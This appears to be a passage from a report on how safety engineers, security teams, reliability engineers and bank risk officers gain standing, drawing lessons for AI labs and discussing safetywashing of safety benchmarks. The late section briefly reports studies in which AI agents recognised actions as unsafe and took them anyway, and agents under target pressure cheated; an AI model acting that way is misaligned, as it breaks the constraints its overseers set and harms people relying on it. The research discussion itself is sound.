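This curve is S-shaped, so small differences matter most in the middle, where good engineers are undecided about joining. An office at exactly 0.5, the tipping point, stays there. An office that starts at 0.55 rises slowly at first, to 0.57 and then 0.61, and reaches 0.92 after six years, while one that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.08. The weaker office needs to gain only 0.05 to reach the tipping point at the start, but after four years it needs about 0.24, nearly five times as much.

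Dulac and colleagues ran their model 200 times, randomly changing the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority quickly became effective and credible, then declined slowly as success made people complacent, and settled at a level that kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its effectiveness and credibility rose at first and then collapsed. Accidents became frequent, and NASA put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had too little credibility to make much difference. Its overwhelmed staff approved large numbers of exceptions to the rules so that the shuttle could keep flying.

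Workload can also contribute to a collapse, through a loop like the one Repenning and Sterman described in manufacturing. Overloaded staff cut corners, and their poor fixes create more problems to investigate. If a team can close 50 cases a month but receives 60, its backlog grows by 10 a month. If a fifth of its closed cases come back because the fixes were poor, the backlog grows by 20 a month. Trusted agents were particularly vulnerable because they also had project work, and the authority's independent budget didn't protect them from project deadlines.

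Dulac and colleagues also looked for early signs of trouble. The number of exceptions granted was a poor warning sign because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation changed earlier. One of the most promising signs was whether the authority could keep recruiting the "best of the best", which NASA could track through job applications, staff turnover and the quality of the people it appointed. A lab could collect the same data about its safety teams fairly easily.

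The 75% depends on the model's assumptions and on the choice to vary them by 30%, so it is not the probability that a real reform will succeed. The simulations also covered 1,000 months, or more than 83 years, while the real shuttle flew for 30 years. Dulac and colleagues built the link between prestige and recruitment into the model from their knowledge of NASA, so the runs can show its consequences but can't confirm that it exists.

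A later study by the same group, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007), provides some evidence for this. It included interviews with 44 NASA employees, many of whom agreed that safety careers had lost prestige by the time of the Columbia accident. Some thought this was partly because safety staff pointed out problems without offering solutions, and others thought safety staff had seemed weak as engineers or leaders. Many also said that when managers assign their most respected people to a problem, everyone else concludes that it matters.

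The 2007 study included a new model of NASA's spacecraft development programme. In the model, raising the power and status of safety analysts made the finished system much safer, with only a slight negative effect on cost and schedule. Giving safety roles to highly regarded technical leaders also made it much safer, with minimal effect on cost and schedule. Such leaders would produce good analyses early, while the design was still easy to change, and designers would listen to them. The study recommended rotating "rising stars" through safety jobs. Again, these results follow from the model's assumptions, including that a star designer is also good at safety analysis.

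### NASA since Columbia

The Columbia board predicted that its changes would be "internally resisted". By the time of the 2007 study, NASA's original design for the technical authority was already running into what Dulac, Owens and colleagues call policy resistance, in which unforeseen side effects delay, dilute or defeat a reform.

The idea has survived but is under strain. NASA says its outside safety panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, listed technical authority among the biggest challenges in its 2025 annual report, along with budgets and staffing. SpaceQ reports that cuts will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) adds that the panel praised NASA's leaders for their dedication and acknowledged progress in managing risk.

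In February 2026 NASA published its findings on the crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner, which had lost manoeuvrability as it approached the International Space Station. NASA blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns. The agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership, not hardware (Michigan Public, 2026). No one died, and the published summary doesn't mention the rank of safety staff. But similar complaints about decision making followed both shuttle accidents, so the reforms evidently did not fix the problem permanently.

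### Organisations where safety kept its authority

The Columbia board compared NASA with organisations that had managed similar dangers better. One was Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors in US Navy ships from design to disposal. By 2003 these reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are mainly responsible for safety, not a separate department that checks other people's designs. Programme managers control cost and schedule but can't waive those requirements by themselves. Engineers can therefore work on safety without leaving mainstream technical work, and the question of whether safety engineers rank below designers mostly doesn't arise.

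Long careers and firm rules help preserve this authority at Naval Reactors. The director is a four-star admiral who serves for at least eight years, so a programme manager can't easily outlast or outrank him. Senior headquarters staff rotate through jobs in the field. The organisation records the reason for every technical requirement, so a newcomer who wants to drop one can first find out why it exists. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management must critically examine the decision itself. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA wasn't using its own accidents to train new engineers.

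The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to prevent submarines from flooding, is a good example of a reform that lasted. The navy started it two months after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Forty years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure, rarely granted exceptions and still trained people on the loss of the Thresher. By contrast, NASA's changes after the Challenger accident had lost much of their force within 17 years.

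The third organisation was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in writing that they are ready to launch. It had about 2,200 technical staff, 29% of them with doctorates, and its own laboratories. Its reviewers could therefore do their own analysis, whereas NASA's safety staff often had to rely on the builder's. The board reported that 2.9% of the launches it checked failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones.

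The board chose these organisations because they had done well, so their success doesn't establish that their structure was the reason, and some unsuccessful organisations may have had the same structure. Air Force and commercial rockets also differ in ways other than who checks them. Even Naval Reactors' 5,500 reactor-years without an accident are compatible with a true rate of about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. Still, all three organisations gave safety decisions to technically strong people and kept programme managers from overruling them or cutting their funding, while NASA had done neither.

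### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of Boeing's own employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees represent the FAA, but Boeing sets their pay. In a 2016 company survey that a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents had seen potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

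After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review, which the FAA's expert panel published in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of the authorised engineers, which gave others fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first. An engineer with the legal power to reject a design may still hesitate if the people she disappoints can affect her pay or ranking. The panel also found that employees doubted that Boeing's channels for reporting safety concerns protected them.

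Human factors specialists, who study how pilots and other people use machines, had lost influence at Boeing. The panel linked this to reorganisations, staff cuts, decentralisation and the relocation of its headquarters. Human factors were central to the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a software fault within seconds. As with the ethics staff in the interview studies of technology companies, reorganisations seem to have reduced the specialists' influence gradually, without anyone having to decide that their work was unimportant.

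In March 2024, two months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing changed how it calculated annual bonuses for non-union staff. In the commercial aircraft division, safety and quality measures would determine 60% of the bonus. Previously, financial results determined 75%, and operational goals, including safety and quality, determined the other 25%.

This is a large change in what the company says it values, but a small incentive for any one person. If $6,000 of an employee's potential $10,000 bonus depends on safety and quality, and she catches a defect that improves the division's score by 0.01%, she earns an extra 60 cents. The bonus may do more to make her colleagues patient, since a production manager who loses a day to her inspection now loses less of his own bonus. It doesn't give safety engineers higher rank or protect them from furloughs. There appears to be no published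 evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that shows whether it changed anyone's decisions or career.

### Rewards in civil nuclear power

*Safety Culture*, a 1991 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, advised managers at nuclear power plants to praise good safety attitudes and seek to give tangible rewards for them. It also advised plants not to base incentives on production alone. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, also expects leaders to align rewards and sanctions with nuclear safety. In the terms of the multitask model, following this advice would raise the reward for safety and limit the reward for output. The advice applies to everyone at a plant and deals less with whether a safety specialist can have as good a career as a designer.

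The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) shows what can happen when a company puts output before safety. Three of its reactors at Fukushima melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO admitted that it had not prepared properly for an accident because it had assumed its plants were already safe and had treated the share of time they were running as an important management issue. Managers who believe a plant is already safe will tend to see somebody who proposes an expensive new flood barrier as wasting money.

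The reform plan included a nuclear safety oversight office that reported to TEPCO's board, so safety staff could reach the board without going through the managers who ran the plants. The company hired a British safety expert, John Crofts, to run the office. It is hard to tell how much the safety staff's standing improved. In 2021 Japan's regulator barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures there, including an employee's use of a colleague's identity card, and it lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. Those failures concerned protection against intruders, so they are only indirect evidence about the standing of reactor safety staff.

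### What do safety engineers earn?

Safety engineers in the US don't seem to be badly paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the median salary in May 2024 was about $110,000 for health and safety engineers, $102,000 for mechanical engineers, $128,000 for nuclear engineers and $135,000 for aerospace engineers. But health and safety engineers work in every industry, and many deal with fires, chemicals or factory accidents. A safety engineer at an aircraft manufacturer may earn more than the median for health and safety engineers, and the Bureau may count her as an aerospace engineer.

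No data have turned up that compare safety and design engineers with the same experience at the same employer. Salaries might not reveal much at NASA anyway, because most of its civil servants are on a government pay scale that gives a safety engineer and a designer of the same grade in the same city similar pay. Their prospects could still differ, depending on how many senior posts each field has and who fills them. The inquiries suggest that NASA's safety engineers mostly lacked influence, staff and esteem, which a salary comparison could easily have missed.

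### Why labs are a harder case

Safety staff in these industries can get authority from the law. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, so Boeing needs its authorised engineers' signatures even when it dislikes their opinions. Nuclear plants and their operators also need licences. A US AI lab doesn't need a comparable licence to release a model, so the power to stop a launch usually comes from the lab's own policy, which its leaders can change. Security staff in software companies have had to build their standing under conditions closer to those at AI labs.

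Aircraft engineers have an agreed standard for failure. Under FAA guidance for large airliners, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. A safety engineer can show that a design misses this target, and a promotion panel can check her reasoning. There is no equally settled figure for how often an AI model may deceive its user, so an AI safety researcher may have to argue for a standard before she can show that a model fails to meet it.

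A safety standard is worth less if the people under pressure to launch can waive it. NASA sorted shuttle parts by the consequences of failure, and the most serious category was for parts whose failure would mean the loss of the crew or the vehicle. At the time of the Columbia accident, 3,222 critical items had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The organisations with the most durable safety authority had also worked with similar technology for decades. A submarine engineer can use the results of earlier designs, and the reasons for old rules often still apply. An AI lab may release a new model every few months, with abilities that the lab's last tests didn't cover, so a safety researcher's expertise can go out of date quickly.

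In this respect labs resemble the shuttle programme more than the navy. NASA had declared the shuttle operational and reduced the staff who checked it, but the Rogers Commission described it as still a new system with little history. A lab could make the same mistake after several successful model releases. NASA kept flying the same type of vehicle, so its engineers could have compared the seals from one flight to the next. A lab's safety team has less to compare, because the next model may fail in a way the last one never did.

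## How did security, reliability and bank risk staff gain standing?

Security and reliability staff at software companies have gained standing since the 1990s, mostly without the legal powers of an aircraft inspector. Bank risk managers have also gained standing, with more help from the law. All three groups try to prevent losses at companies that make their money from something else.

### Security chiefs and their staff

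In 1995 the bank Citicorp hired Steve Katz, widely considered the first chief information security officer (CISO), after a Russian hacker transferred about $10 million out of customers' accounts. Regulators later helped spread the role. New York's financial regulator has required the banks and insurers it supervises to appoint a CISO since 2017. Since 2023, US stock market rules have required listed companies to disclose serious breaches and describe how their managers handle cyber risk.

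The research company IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 662 chief information security officers (CISOs) between April and November 2025. At large companies, 47% had an executive-level title, up from 33% in 2023, according to *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026). But 64% of all respondents still reported to an IT executive, and only 11% reported to the chief executive, according to CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026). A CISO who reports to the head of IT may have to criticise her own boss's systems, much as safety engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had to.

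Heidrick & Struggles' *2025 Global Chief Information Security Officer Compensation Survey* (2026) found that 42% of 371 security chiefs reported to the chief executive, three times the share a year earlier. The gap between this figure and the other survey's 11% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The two surveys probably reached different kinds of people, since Heidrick & Struggles recruits senior executives and also counted chief security officers, who may have wider jobs. A change in who answered may also explain part of the threefold rise in one year.

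Chief information security officers (CISOs) are well paid, but their seniority doesn't necessarily bring their teams more resources. BetaNews' *The rise of the million dollar CISO* gives average pay of $700,000 at large companies and $1.1 million at those with revenue above $20 billion. ASIS International's *More Money for More Problems* reports that CISO pay in the US and Canada rose by an average of 6.7% in 2025, while security budgets grew by 4%, the slowest growth in five years. In the IANS survey, 52% of CISOs said their responsibilities were no longer fully manageable.

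No recent survey appears to compare the pay of security and product engineers at the same level and employer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at about $125,000 for information security analysts and $133,000 for software developers, a gap of 6%. Many of those analysts work in hospitals, banks or government, so the gap among engineers at technology companies could be larger or smaller.

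A product engineer can often finish and release a feature with her own team, but a security engineer who finds a flaw in it has less influence because she usually needs that team to stop and fix it. Nate Warfield, who joined Microsoft's security response centre in 2016, told the news organisation ProPublica that people at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, got promoted for releasing something new, but not for fixing a lot of security bugs.

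### Microsoft's two campaigns

Microsoft had tried to change this long before Warfield arrived. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through its server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all staff a memo, "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Thousands of Windows developers then stopped writing new features for about two months to take training and search their code for flaws. From 2004, most products had to pass a review by security specialists before release.

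A central group ran the programme, and by 2012 specialists worked throughout the company, according to Microsoft. Two years later Microsoft broke up the central group during a round of layoffs and moved its remaining staff into the cloud and legal divisions. A reasonable argument for the move was that specialists close to a product can catch problems earlier, but it also put more of them under managers who had products to sell.

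In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the Microsoft email accounts of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the breach and reported in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. In May 2024 Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. The company also appointed deputy CISOs for all its engineering divisions. They report to the company's CISO, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, which makes it harder for the head of a product division to overrule the person checking that division.

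That August, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. Employees must describe what they have done for it, and managers are supposed to treat this as a key input when they recommend rewards. A poor record can affect promotions, raises and bonuses, according to an internal memo reported in Warren's *Every Microsoft employee is now being judged on their security work*. Technical staff are expected to build security into a product from the start. The rule therefore rewards product engineers as well as security specialists for security work, which should make the engineers more willing to help when a specialist reports a flaw.

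Security affects executive pay less than the announcement suggests. According to Fintool's *Satya Nadella*, operational results determined 30% of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus for the year to June 2025, and financial results determined the rest. The operational part covered three areas: security; culture; and products, customers and other stakeholders. Nadella's bonus was $9.56 million, or 127.4% of target, so the target was $7.5 million. If security counted for a third of the operational part, it accounted for 10% of the target, or $750,000.

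Nadella's total pay that year was about $96.5 million, most of it in shares. The targets for his new share awards covered cloud services, consumer services and Xbox, but not security. So failing completely on security would have cost him less than 1% of his pay, unless a breach also hurt sales or the share price. His pay fell to $90.6 million the following year because of weaker Xbox revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*).

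The board can also depart from the formula. In 2024 Nadella asked it to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and he received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% that year, to $79 million.

By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into the new campaign, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the campaign's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. Engineers' sentiment about security had risen 9 points since February 2024, according to an earlier Microsoft report.

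These are the company's own figures, and none of them concerns promotion. Some couldn't help a manager decide whom to promote. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training that covers security, so completing it doesn't distinguish one employee from another. The campaign also didn't prevent another embarrassment. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that the company's first patches hadn't fully fixed. Old code may have been to blame. To find out whether security work has gained standing, Microsoft would have to compare the promotion rates of people who did a lot of it with those of similar colleagues, before and after 2024.

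### Making a name by finding flaws

Security researchers can also gain recognition through bug bounties, which don't depend on their employer's promotion panel. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Netscape, an early web browser company, started one in 1995, and Google began paying for reports of flaws in its Chrome browser and its websites in 2010.

The researcher sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce the attack. The company checks it, pays the researcher based on how much harm the flaw could do, and fixes the product. It then usually publishes a notice that names the researcher. Many flaws also get a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and researchers can list these numbers on a CV much as scientists list papers.

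A few people have become rich this way. In 2019 Santiago Lopez, a self-taught 19-year-old from Argentina, became the first person to earn $1 million through HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organizations. Most earn far less. In 2024 Google paid nearly $12 million to more than 600 researchers, an average of under $20,000 each. For many of them, the record of what they found is probably worth more than the money, because it can lead to a job.

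Google went further in 2014 with Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for serious flaws in any widely used software, including that of Google's competitors. The team gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw, sometimes longer, and then publishes the technical details. Developers met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws the team reported in its first five years. Because managers at a rival company know the details will come out, a researcher doesn't have to persuade them that the flaw matters.

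Members publish long explanations of their best discoveries under their own names. One member, Jann Horn, was among the researchers who independently discovered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most of the world's computer processors. His role became public within hours of the news breaking in January 2018.

Finding security flaws is easy to reward, because anyone with the same software can check that an attack works. Bounties and fame go to people who find flaws, but companies also need people who prevent them. Google's Android team reduced the share of its vulnerabilities caused by memory errors from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, largely by writing new code in programming languages that prevent such errors. The team could show its success because it had years of earlier Android flaws to compare against.

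### Why Google's reliability engineers aren't second class

Companies traditionally had developers who wrote software and a separate operations staff who kept it running. Developers got credit for changes, but most outages follow a change, so the two groups wanted different things. Operations staff also spent much of their time on repetitive chores and usually had lower status.

In 2003 Google asked Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, to run a team of seven that looked after its live services. He staffed it with people who could program and would get bored doing the same task by hand. Google called the job site reliability engineering (SRE). *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff, describes the system.

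Between 50% and 60% of Google's reliability engineers had passed the company's normal hiring process for software engineers. The others had come very close and knew things that most software engineers don't, such as the internals of operating systems or how networks behave. Engineers could also transfer between reliability and product teams. Developers therefore had little reason to assume that reliability engineers hadn't been good enough to become developers.

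Google also limited routine operations work, such as answering alarms and handling requests, to half of a reliability team's time. The other half went to engineering projects, often software to automate the routine work. If a team of eight has enough routine work for six people, it is two people's work over the limit, and managers send the excess back to the developers. Developers then have to handle more of the bug reports and take shifts responding to alarms until the service needs less attention. A reliability team can refuse a service that isn't ready, and in extreme cases it can hand one back entirely.

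Error budgets also settle many arguments about launches. The people responsible for a service agree on a target, such as working 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. Over 90 days, that allows about 130 minutes of downtime, so a two-hour outage leaves less than ten minutes. Once the budget has run out, developers generally have to stop launching new features until the service recovers. While some of the budget remains, they can use it for risky launches, so reliability engineers don't have to oppose every change or argue that perfection is worthwhile.

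The hiring standard probably raises esteem the most, because it affects what colleagues assume before they have seen any of a person's work. The limit on routine work matters for promotion, because an engineer who has written a tool that halves the number of alarms can describe it to a panel, while one who has spent the year answering alarms can show only that the service kept running. The power to hand a service back gives reliability teams influence, since developers don't want to answer its alarms at night. Google's other rules, such as limiting the number of incidents per shift and reviewing accidents without assigning blame, make the job more bearable and encourage honesty, but they affect status less.

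This account comes from the people who built the system, and Google hasn't published a comparison of promotion rates for reliability and product engineers. Many other companies have adopted the job title, and a company can easily give it to an operations team without giving the team the power to refuse work.

### Chief risk officers and bank losses

Banking has the best statistical evidence on whether the standing of a preventive job affects losses. A bank's traders can earn large bonuses from investments that do well in most years but occasionally lose huge sums. The chief risk officer (CRO) is supposed to restrain them, which is difficult if they outrank her.

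Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a paper that the *Journal of Finance* published the following year, measured the strength of risk management at 72 listed US bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. The 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The researchers collected six facts about each bank in each year:

- whether it had a CRO or an equivalent officer;
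- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined these into a risk management index with principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. The weights therefore come from the data rather than the researchers' opinions.

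The pay ratio averaged 31%, but it is a rough figure. Companies only have to disclose the pay of their five highest-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in 20.5% of cases. For most of the others, Ellul and Yerramilli used the pay of the fifth-highest-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point from the resulting ratio. This probably overstates the standing of many risk officers, and they argue that it makes a link between the pay ratio and risk harder to find.

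Their main measure of danger, tail risk, is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had about 11% less tail risk for each standard deviation increase in the index, a typical difference between banks. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, estimates of this reduction ranged from 5% to 13%. A 13% reduction would turn a fall of 4.7% on a bad day into one of about 4.1%.

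A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and respect its risk officer, without the officer having any effect. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out in several ways, including by looking at changes within the same bank, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, because those decisions shouldn't reflect the bank's own attitude to risk. The link remained in both tests. But banks of similar size may also have made similar investments, and Ellul and Yerramilli accept that changing attitudes to risk probably explain part of the result.

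The evidence for pay alone is much weaker. Ellul and Yerramilli separated the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight. Banks with higher relative CRO pay before the crisis had higher profits during it, but better oversight mainly accounted for the lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher share returns. When they compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither pay nor oversight had a statistically significant link with tail risk. Their results therefore don't establish that raising the CRO's pay would by itself make a bank safer.

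*Chronicles of risk management practices in EU banks* (2026) repeated the analysis for listed banks in 12 European countries from 2000 to 2016. Banks with a higher index again had lower tail risk, and they did better in both normal years and the crisis.

### When the law required a risk officer

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer (CRO). Some banks already had both. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and two colleagues compared these banks with those the law forced to change, before and after each complied. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. They found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

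*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports results from 120 versions of the analysis. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and showed no clear change in the rest. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to repeat the comparison for chief risk officers (CROs), so the evidence on CROs is more limited. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found that risk fell after the law passed but didn't attribute the fall to these two requirements.

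This result contradicts Ellul and Yerramilli's less directly than it seems to. The law could make a bank appoint a risk officer without making its traders listen to her. Ellul and Yerramilli's index also counts whether she is an executive and how well she is paid, and a reluctant bank could deny her executive rank and pay her little. But banks that voluntarily give their risk officers high rank may already be careful, in which case the rank is partly a result of their caution.

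*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) poses a harsher challenge. It examined 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays). JPMorgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold.

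They propose two reasons. CROs wanted to maximise profit for a given level of risk, which made the new derivatives attractive to them. Once a bank had a senior person in charge of risk, managers on the trading desks may also have felt less need to police themselves. Pernell told the University of Toronto that risk managers had lost power during the boom of the 1990s and regained it by emphasising profit. If so, risk managers gained rank partly by giving up some of the caution that had made them useful.

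### Where a crisis or a regulator did the work

In security and banking, the biggest gains mostly followed a disaster or pressure from government. The average bank's risk management index rose most in 2000, after the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and a 1999 law that let banks enter riskier businesses. The crisis apparently raised the standing of risk staff across the industry, but the banks whose shares fell most in 1998 strengthened their risk management no more than the others did.

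Standing gained in a crisis can also fade. Risk managers lost influence in the 1990s when fear of another catastrophe receded, and Microsoft needed a second security campaign 22 years after the first. NASA's safety staff went through a similar cycle. A company that raises the rank of its preventive staff in response to a disaster seems to need a rule that still binds its managers once they stop worrying.

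Reliability engineering is the clearest exception, because Google built it without being prompted by a regulator or a famous accident. Google's large websites had small failures all the time, and each one lost the company users or advertising revenue within minutes. A reliability team could therefore demonstrate an improvement in a few months, while a bank's risk officer might wait ten years for a crisis to show she was right. Google's services were also growing so fast that running them by hand would have required an enormous operations staff, so engineers who automated the work saved the company money even when there were no outages.

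Staff in all three fields can put a monetary figure on at least some failures, and other employers compete to hire people with their skills. This helps with pay and titles, but their influence seems to depend more on what happens when a product team ignores their advice. At Google, the developers may have to stop launching features and answer their own alarms, and a software company that ignores Project Zero can expect its flaw to be published after 90 days. By contrast, a bank that appointed a risk officer only because the law required one could overrule her and still comply fully with the law.

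## Can rewarding safety work backfire?

Higher rewards could draw talented people into safety work without making a lab safer. Bank risk managers, for example, may have risen in rank partly by becoming less cautious. At an AI lab, capabilities researchers could start calling their work safety, and safety jobs could attract people who care less about safety itself. Safety staff could also become so rich that they no longer want delays, or so prominent that everyone else stops worrying about safety.

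### Capabilities work under a safety label

If a lab promotes people faster for safety work, some capabilities researchers will describe their projects as safety work. Many could do so honestly, because the line between safety and capabilities work is vague and teams usually state their own aims. Presenting capabilities work as safety work is called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks a developer could improve on just by building a more capable model.

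The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They used principal component analysis to combine these into a single capabilities score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

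| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
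| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A team could therefore report progress on TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, without working on its honesty. This wouldn't work for sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable.

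Ren and colleagues blamed safetywashing partly on public relations and grant applications. They also described "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. This matters most for promotion, since a panel short of time may judge work by the name of the team behind it.

Later studies support the warning about particular benchmarks, but they don't show that safety scores generally follow capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 newer models on benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. Models' headline scores had a 76% correlation with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they labelled safe had only a 16% correlation with those scores. A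 model that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the headline score.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several benchmarks in which agents recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway. This gap between knowing what is safe and acting safely may be why scores on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, rise with capability while sycophancy scores fall.

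Research on model size gives mixed results too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger models resisted attacks better in one family and worse in four others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet a target, and found that greater capability helped some models to cheat and others to see why they shouldn't. *aiXamine* (2026) attributes a model's safety mainly to training after pretraining. That is encouraging for safety researchers, because it suggests that their choices affect safety in a way that size alone doesn't.

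The weaker correlations in the 2024 study are also imprecise, though the strongest are too large to be luck. With 26 models, a true correlation of 30% could easily be measured as anything from about −10% to 60%.

A lab can guard against relabelling by testing a safety method on a fixed model. If the model behaves better with the method than without it, extra size can't be the reason. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of testing this way would last, because researchers in other areas have drifted away from similar norms. But a promotion panel can enforce the norm more easily than a research field can, because it can refuse to promote people who ignore it.

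It is harder to tell whether real progress on a benchmark prevents harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

If researchers were relabelling capabilities work as safety work, the number of safety projects would jump soon after the rewards improved, but the people, methods and measures of success would stay the same. A lab could check by removing team names from its project descriptions and asking outside researchers to sort the projects into safety and capabilities work. If they classed 15% of "safety" projects as capabilities work before the change and 40% afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the label was attracting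 capabilities work.

### Would better rewards attract less committed people?

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, show why an employer should care about motives. In their model, a worker's effort e is also the chance that her project succeeds, and it costs her e²/2. The employer values success at π and pays a bonus b for it. The worker also values success at θ for its own sake, so she chooses

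e = b + θ.

If she has no better offer elsewhere, the employer does best by setting

b = (π − θ)/2,

or by paying no bonus if she cares more about success than the employer does. Let π be 0.6. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A committed worker with θ = 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time. A lab that replaced the second with the first would pay twice the bonus for a third less success.

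If the committed worker could get a job elsewhere worth 0.15 to her after accounting for her effort, the employer would have to raise her bonus to about 0.25, and her chance of success would rise to about 55%. So even a team of committed people has to pay more when profit-seeking employers become richer, as capabilities employers have.

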